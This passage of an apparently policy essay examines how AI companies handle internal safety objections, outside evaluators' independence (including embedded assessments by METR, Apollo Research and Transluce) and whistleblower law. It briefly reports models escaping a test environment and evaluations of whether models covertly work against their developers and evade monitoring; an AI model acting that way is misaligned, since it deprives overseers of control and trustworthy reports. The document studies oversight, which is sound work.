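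People who had filed opinions gave a more positive account in a 2014 NRC survey. All nine who responded said that management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. But the NRC surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, and those who had left might have been less satisfied. An AI company that wants to know how dissenters fare should also survey those who have left.

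The NRC blacked out parts of the 2018 study because so few people had filed that even the statistics might have identified them. An AI safety team has the same problem on a smaller scale. If an anonymous objection cites a test that only four people ran, readers can narrow the author down to those four, and anyone who heard one of them make the same argument at lunch last week can tell who wrote it.

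Under the NRC's 2023 rules, its panels don't consider fully anonymous opinions, but a manager or the programme's manager can file on an employee's behalf and relay questions and answers about the evidence. This keeps the employee's name from the panel, though the agency warns that it can't always protect the employee's identity. In a team of six, it would be more honest to assume that people will guess who filed. A company can then focus on checking what happens to the employee's ratings, projects and access to models over the following year.

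### Minor filings and delay

The government agencies' experience suggests that a formal procedure would not produce an unmanageable number of complaints, as managers may fear. The NRC has roughly 3,000 employees, so ten cases a year is about one for every 300 people. Safety researchers would probably file more often, since judging risks is their job, but a company could handle several times that rate.

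Some filings will concern small matters. About 50 of the Dissent Channel's first 200 messages were on general topics such as housing allowances. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) reserved the channel for substantive foreign policy and excluded most complaints about management and personnel. The NRC has preferred to accept filings from nearly everyone and spend less time on minor cases. Since 2026 it has ranked each filing by safety significance and checked whether it has already dealt with the same issue.

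Ranking objections by importance saves time, but it gives a lot of power to the people who do it. A researcher and a manager who disagree about a launch often agree on the test results but not on whether those results matter. If a product manager could mark the researcher's objection as minor, that would settle the dispute before the panel met. The adjudicator should do the ranking, and staff should be able to see a list of the objections that got only a brief review.

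Either side can also use delay as a tactic. A researcher who has known about a problem for three weeks might file an objection the evening before a launch. Leadership might prolong a review until the model is out and the objection no longer matters. Punishing all late filings would be a mistake, because some test results arrive only in the last few days. The adjudicator can check when the evidence became available instead of guessing at motives.

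Whether the release should wait depends mainly on how easily the company could reverse it. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it on day 10 if the researcher turns out to be right, though some harm may already have happened. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so even a fairly weak objection is worth a ten-day wait.

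## Making red teams and outside evaluators independent

Whoever rules on an objection to a launch has to rely on test results, and at an AI company most tests are run by people whose careers leadership controls. A company can reduce leadership's influence over the results by giving some of the testing to people who depend on the company less. The company will probably call these evaluators independent, but they can still depend on it completely in some ways.

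### Six powers over an evaluator

Somebody selects the evaluator, pays for the work, decides which questions it covers, grants access to models and staff, controls publication, and can end the contract or the job. These are typical arrangements:

| Power | Internal red team | Team reporting to the board | Contracted evaluator | Publicly appointed auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selects | Managers | The board, at least for the team's head | The company | A public authority |
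| Pays | The company, partly in equity | The company, from a budget the board sets | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The authority, perhaps from a levy on companies |
| Sets the scope | Leadership | The team and the board | The company and the evaluator, by negotiation | The law and the authority |
| Grants access | Managers, usually generously | Managers, but the board can overrule them | The company, under the contract | The company, under legal compulsion |
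| Controls publication | The company | The board | Varies with the contract | The authority, within secrecy laws |
| Can end the work | Managers | The board | The company, at the latest when the contract expires | The authority |

An internal red team usually has the best access of any evaluator and the least protection. Its members can read the code, question the engineers who wrote it, and test a model months before release. But a manager can move them to other work the week after they report an awkward finding.

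A team that reports to the board is better protected from managers but still needs their cooperation every day. Its members may not feel very independent if most of their wealth is in company shares, so the board would do better to pay them in cash. A publicly appointed auditor has the most freedom but probably knows the least about what to ask for.

Letting a company choose its evaluator can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a safeguard fails in 10% of attacks, and five evaluators could measure this. Their methods push their results above or below the true rate, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An evaluator chosen at random will report 10% on average. A company that knows which evaluator is most lenient and picks it will get a reported rate of about 6.5% on average.

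Refusing the company's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so no AI company can cut off its funding. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

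METR can't study unreleased models unless a company gives it access. It examined several companies' best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each company could withdraw at any point. An evaluator in this position may worry about losing access much as a consulting firm worries about losing its next fee.

### An experiment on pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system, and published the results in 2013.

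The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings soon afterwards, a procedure called back-checking.
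- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made them up or adjusted them.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as meeting a limit when it didn't. The more honest reports also led factories to cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

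Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the same auditor reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is hard to argue that the old system simply had worse auditors. This also suggests that hiring evaluators for their integrity is not enough if the company still controls everything else.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because auditors in the new system got all four together. A company that lets an outside body choose its evaluator but still pays the evaluator directly can't count on a similar improvement. Back-checks probably mattered a good deal. If engineers repeat 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of those repeated.

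The gains may be smaller at AI companies. Many of Gujarat's auditors were misreporting a simple measurement, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. Engineers could also remeasure a chimney within days, but they couldn't have checked an opinion that a test was too easy in the same way. Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, and very few organisations can currently judge whether a model is hiding its intentions.

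Still, AI companies could copy most of the design. Several of them could pay into a fund, and a body they don't control could draw an evaluator from a list for each assessment. A second evaluator could repeat one test in five. A single company could start with the repeated tests, which would also check its own red team's work.

### The standing of risk officers in banks

A bank's risk managers have a job similar to that of an internal safety team. They are supposed to stop traders and lenders from taking risks that could ruin the bank, but the traders and lenders usually earn the bank more money and have more influence.

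In 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published a study of how much standing these risk managers had at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. They measured that standing with an index of factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

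Banks with a higher score before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured the index before the losses, so the losses can't have caused the scores. But a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer might add little. Nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random, and statistical controls can't capture everything about a bank's culture.

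The study therefore can't show how much safer an AI company would become if it promoted its head of safety. But it does justify an easy check of that person's status. If the head of safety earns far less than the head of product and rarely meets the board, the company has probably given the job less authority than its public statements suggest. A high rank wouldn't prove that the job has authority, since a company can give someone a senior title and then ignore them.

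### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Typing questions into the finished product also can't reveal risks that come from the company's procedures, such as monitoring that misses some uses of a model.

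Embedded assessors are meant to solve this. They are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them in the leading AI companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the head of rival xAI, supported the idea, and on 12 September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is less demanding. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

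Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and does not pay METR for the work.

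Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as saying it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

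METR had already used a similar right in March, when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports (METR, 2026). It listed five redactions and judged each one. It thought publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk. It also corrected the label on one passage, which was marked as intellectual property but was only commercially sensitive.

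The redactions were much more serious in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

That is a respectable reason, especially for people who worry about a race. But readers still have to trust METR on the points that matter most, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic and METR may have agreed on separate terms for this assessment. Readers comparing evaluators should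 therefore check the terms of each report rather than rely on the company's general announcement.

Anthropic's other choices of evaluator raise questions about independence. The company is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but the team that sells those services would not welcome a harsh assessment by its colleagues.

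### OpenAI's pilot, clause by clause

OpenAI's starting terms were less generous. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who had to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. The contract's terms were confidential, as were the outputs of unreleased models. A tester whose paper OpenAI blocked might therefore have been unable to explain what had happened. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, but never made payment depend on a particular result.

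On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
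| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |

OpenAI chose the broad subjects, and the assessors have some freedom within them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason about it, somebody could detect the reasoning. These are good claims for an outsider to test because evidence could show any of them to be false.

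The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between outsiders who check a company's safety claims and outsiders who add to its capacity for testing. Goodfire mostly does the second, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent checking.

**On-site access.** The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI. Their access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists Transluce's access as a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected alignment tests and many transcripts. Transluce can also read the models' unedited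 reasoning. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The clause on talking to employees matters most to researchers who are afraid to object through their own reporting line. An embedded assessor could be an ally like the one who made people less likely to conform in Asch's experiments. But Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. A researcher without that approval who wants to mention a weak test in confidence would therefore have to accept that the company will find out, and the arrangement comes only weeks after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang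 and Balesni.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. OpenAI may have a fair concern, because an employee can be mistaken, and a formal statement gives the public something to hold the company to. The rule works well enough for facts that are in the records, but badly when the only evidence is three people's memory of a manager telling them to drop a test. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the test.

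**Disputes.** Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go directly to the committee. This is better than letting the managers it is assessing make the final decision. However, the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is one of the other two, so a fair hearing may depend a good deal on him.

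OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally stops assessors from taking a job with a company they have just assessed, or from assessing a company they have just left. Without one, an assessor might be hoping for a job offer from the company while writing the report on it. US law similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

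The four organisations have ties that readers should know about, though none is disqualifying. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, was an early investor in Goodfire. Mowshowitz also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI on training methods meant to stop models from scheming, so Apollo may now have to judge methods it helped to test. That probably adds to its expertise and slightly weakens its independence.

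OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when people will see a company's secrets. But a company could also use it to keep out its harshest critic, so it would help if Transluce published how many people OpenAI rejects.

OpenAI has made the most progress since 2025 on publication. Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and both can describe the restrictions they worked under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The protocols also provide for a responsible disclosure period, which normally gives a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it.

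Transluce has accepted a more troubling restriction. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings. The models that escaped in July had not yet been released either, so Transluce could find similar behaviour in an internal model and be unable to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, complained in October that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and Transluce's agreement leaves that decision with OpenAI for internal models.

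### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx valued interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also find the conditions unacceptable.

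Apollo has since complained too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. The complaint is awkward for OpenAI, but it suggests that Apollo's right to describe its limits is real, since Apollo used it publicly with most of the pilot still to come.

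OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

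OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily and with credible partners, and he hopes it is a step towards the original promise.

Starting small seems sensible when OpenAI is letting four outside organisations into its offices, and it plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse for OpenAI's rules about employees, because Anthropic had no standards to follow either and told its staff to treat METR like colleagues. As of early December, Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to what both companies promised, though OpenAI has let in more organisations with different specialities.

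### What independence costs

Outside evaluators know less than employees do. An employee who has worked on a filter for a year knows which of its test results nobody believes, while a visitor may spend much of a six-week pilot learning where the results are, and every request for further access takes time. Embedding evaluators reduces this disadvantage, and deep access sometimes produces useful findings. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), for example, exposed weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

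Outside evaluators also give thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and somebody later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works on company laptops in the company's offices is less exposed, which is a good argument for on-site work. But the company then controls the machines on which the assessors write their criticism, so the assessors may want to keep their drafts elsewhere.

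People who stay long enough to understand a company may become reluctant to upset it. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom US regulators place in large banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned one such examiner, Carmen Segarra, to Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. If her account is true, the pressure came from her superiors at the regulator, even though Goldman neither chose nor paid her.

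Rotating examiners between companies would help with this, although it would sacrifice some of the knowledge they have built up. It would also help if evaluators' employers didn't rate them on how smoothly their visits went.

An evaluator's interest in the next contract is a subtler problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but its pilot should end around mid-January, and the two have not yet agreed on terms for the larger assessment meant to follow. Transluce may therefore have to write up the first assessment while negotiating access for the second. Even without any threat, it could soften "we found serious gaps" to "we identified opportunities for improvement".

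A company that wants to avoid this can agree to several assessments at once, guarantee access for about two years, and let its board's safety committee decide whether to renew. It could also agree to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early. Evaluators have some bargaining power, since a company that has promised outside scrutiny would look bad if METR or Apollo withdrew. They would have more if they all refused certain terms, such as a ban on publishing anything about internal models.

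### Audits that the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Such a law takes away companies' power to invite no evaluator at all, but it doesn't automatically take away their other powers. If each developer picks its auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire somebody else the next year, Illinois will have a system much like the one that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

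The state could make auditors more independent without employing AI experts itself, by drawing them at random from an approved list, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests. The main obstacle will be the shortage of qualified people, since the best candidates mostly work for the companies or did so recently. Requiring a long cooling-off period before they can audit might disqualify half of them, but if the period is too short, someone might audit a safeguard they designed.

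In a legal audit, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy can pass a company whose policy is weak. The auditor would also need to be able to ask whether the tests were good enough and to hear from the people who ran them.

The European Union has come closer to a publicly appointed auditor. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access from the developer, including to source code. The developer doesn't choose these experts and can't end their work. But they could still spend weeks examining the wrong part of a model if the researcher who knows where the problem is is afraid to talk to them.

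## Protecting people who leave or report outside the company

A researcher who talks to a regulator or journalist may anger their employer and break a contract. Contracts can restrict what people say long after they leave, when the company can no longer rate or dismiss them.

### How a contract puts a price on criticism

Technology companies normally have staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids revealing non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts. Someone who has signed one might break it just by saying that the company's published safety framework is weak.

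Equity lets the company enforce such terms without going to court. The prospect of losing unvested equity mainly discourages people from resigning or risking dismissal. But a contract may also let the company cancel vested equity or buy it back cheaply.

The company may also control who can sell their shares. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff mostly sell them in tender offers, where investors buy at a set price. If the company decides who can take part, it can exclude a critic, who may be left with shares worth millions on paper and no way to sell them. This power shrinks once the company goes public and people can sell on an exchange.

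These threats can work even if the company never carries them out. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity and is considering giving an interview that criticizes the company. She thinks there is a 20% chance the company would cancel her equity and a 30% chance it would exclude her from share sales for years, which would halve the equity's value to her. Her expected loss from giving the interview is $700,000, even if the company has never punished anybody.

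### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Refusing put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He has said this was about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused without knowing whether he would keep the money.

The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders learned of it so late. Kelsey Piper described it in Vox in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing this should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, and messages warning a departing employee that refusing to sign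 could affect their equity.

Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity and that it released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. CNBC reported in June that in some past tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI promised to treat both groups equally from then on.

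Press coverage, not a court or a regulator, brought about the reversal. An employee of a less famous company might not have gotten the same result.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

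1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Companies will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

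The companies have come closest to meeting the first principle. OpenAI says it has dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and its policy on raising concerns recognises employees' right to report to regulators. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained such terms, and said it would not enforce them. In its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist. Google has published no comparable promise for Google DeepMind.

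None of the three has accepted the fourth principle, and their confidentiality terms remain in force. OpenAI relied on its confidentiality rules, not a ban on criticism, when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026. A researcher who leaves today can therefore call a company reckless, but may still be unable to reveal the test result that led them to think so.

### The law in December 2026

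No US federal law protects AI whistleblowers as such, so a researcher's rights depend largely on where they work. The main rules, with the leading federal proposal, are these:

| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns | Where they can report | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
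| New York, Labor Law section 740 (in force) | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, SB 315 and the state's Whistleblower Act (SB 315 from 1 January 2027) | Safety staff under SB 315, any employee under the older act | Catastrophic risk under SB 315, any substantial and specific danger under the older act, and breaches of law | State agencies, federal authorities, managers | Mainly those of the older act, such as reinstatement and back pay |
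| EU, Whistleblower Directive (for the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Set by each country, with a presumption of retaliation |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law, security failures, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

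The whistleblower chapter of California's *SB 53* forbids retaliation and contracts that prevent a protected report. A court can order temporary relief, possibly including reinstatement, once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary relief could help a researcher more than damages awarded years later.

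It is less clear which employees SB 53 covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming. An earlier version of the bill protected them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Employees who aren't covered can still report breaches of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law.

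SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to LawAI, a researcher needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The law may therefore not protect someone who reports a sincere hunch and then loses their anonymity.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 without the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less because the state's ordinary labour law is already broad. The text of that labour law published by the New York State Senate protects employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law, and even if making such reports is part of their job, as it is for safety researchers. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to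 tell their employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including one for imminent and serious danger.

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of California's whistleblower wording but not its rule on the burden of proof. The amended Whistleblower Act in the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, is more useful to most staff. It protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315's whistleblower rules start in 2027, a year before the duty to publish a safety framework. Some breaches of SB 315 therefore won't be possible when the whistleblower rules take effect.

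Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Companies and authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who could face retaliation over a report, which would matter to the many AI researchers whose partners work in the same industry. The European Commission's AI Office runs an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool. But employment law is national, so a researcher in San Francisco who uses that tool may get little protection from European courts.

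British law covers Google DeepMind's London staff. Since 1998, it has protected reports that someone's health or safety is in danger and voided contract terms that forbid such reports.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress with five co-sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, an employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

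The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, also has a section against retaliation. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

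Employees of listed companies may have another way to report concerns. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that they can report suspected securities fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This could help Google DeepMind's US staff if Alphabet misled investors about a safety problem, and Anthropic's staff once the company is listed.

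### When the danger breaks no law

Suppose a researcher had realised in June 2026 that OpenAI's models might escape from their test environment and told a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected the researcher, because running a badly isolated test was not obviously illegal.

SB 53 partly solves this problem by protecting reports of catastrophic risk, but it defines that risk narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. If a researcher finds that a model would help a criminal shut down hospitals under the criminal's step-by-step direction, the risk falls outside the definition, regardless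 of how many patients might die.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company publishes a claim that its safeguards work, and a researcher has good reason to think the company knows otherwise, the researcher can report a breach of the law without having to predict a disaster. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it won't help much when leadership honestly believes a test was good enough and the researcher doesn't.

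The federal bill would protect reports of smaller dangers, but it defines the reportable wrong as a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that the employee might then have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while the company could call almost any response appropriate. They otherwise support the bill, and their objection seems right, especially for AI companies, which can usually produce a risk report, a mitigation plan and minutes of a meeting. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests also protecting people who report that a company broke its own safety rules, which would be easier to prove than a danger.

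### How the burden of proof changes a case

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, works on a safety team in San Francisco. On 10 March she tells her manager and California's Attorney General that a new model could help an amateur release a dangerous virus. On 20 May her rating falls from "exceeds expectations" to "meets expectations". In September the company dismisses her, saying that she delivered two reports late. Both reports were late, but her manager had also written in an email that Ruth "makes every launch harder".

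Suppose a judge, after hearing all the evidence, thinks there is a 70% chance that the employee's warning played some part in her dismissal and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her without it.

| Rule | What Ruth has to show | What the company has to show | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The warning must have made the difference | That she would probably have kept her job without it (the judge thinks 40%) | Nothing further | She loses |
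| California and the federal bill | That the warning probably contributed (70%) | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway (60%) | She wins |
| EU directive | That she made a protected report and then suffered harm | That it had justified grounds for the dismissal | She probably wins |

Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", but it means much more than 51%, so 60% would not normally be enough. If the company had a memo from February planning to close Ruth's team, the judge might put the chance that she would have been dismissed anyway at 95%, and she would lose in California too. The rule therefore doesn't give weak performers a job for life, though some managers fear it does.

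The lower rating is harder to challenge than the dismissal. A dismissal has a date, a stated reason and an obvious harm, but "meets expectations" is an opinion that the manager may sincerely hold. Ruth would also have to convince the court that the rating harmed her enough. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), a case under California's discrimination law, the state's Supreme Court required an employer's action to materially affect the terms of employment, but allowed courts to consider a series of smaller acts together. Ruth would do best to present the rating, any lost projects and the dismissal as parts of one campaign. The EU directive makes a low rating easier to challenge because it lists negative performance assessments and withheld promotions as forms of retaliation.

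Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the employee's report, unless the employer can show otherwise. The presumption would cover Ruth's rating, which came 71 days after her report, but not her dismissal, which came after six months. A company with good legal advice would wait until the 90 days had passed.

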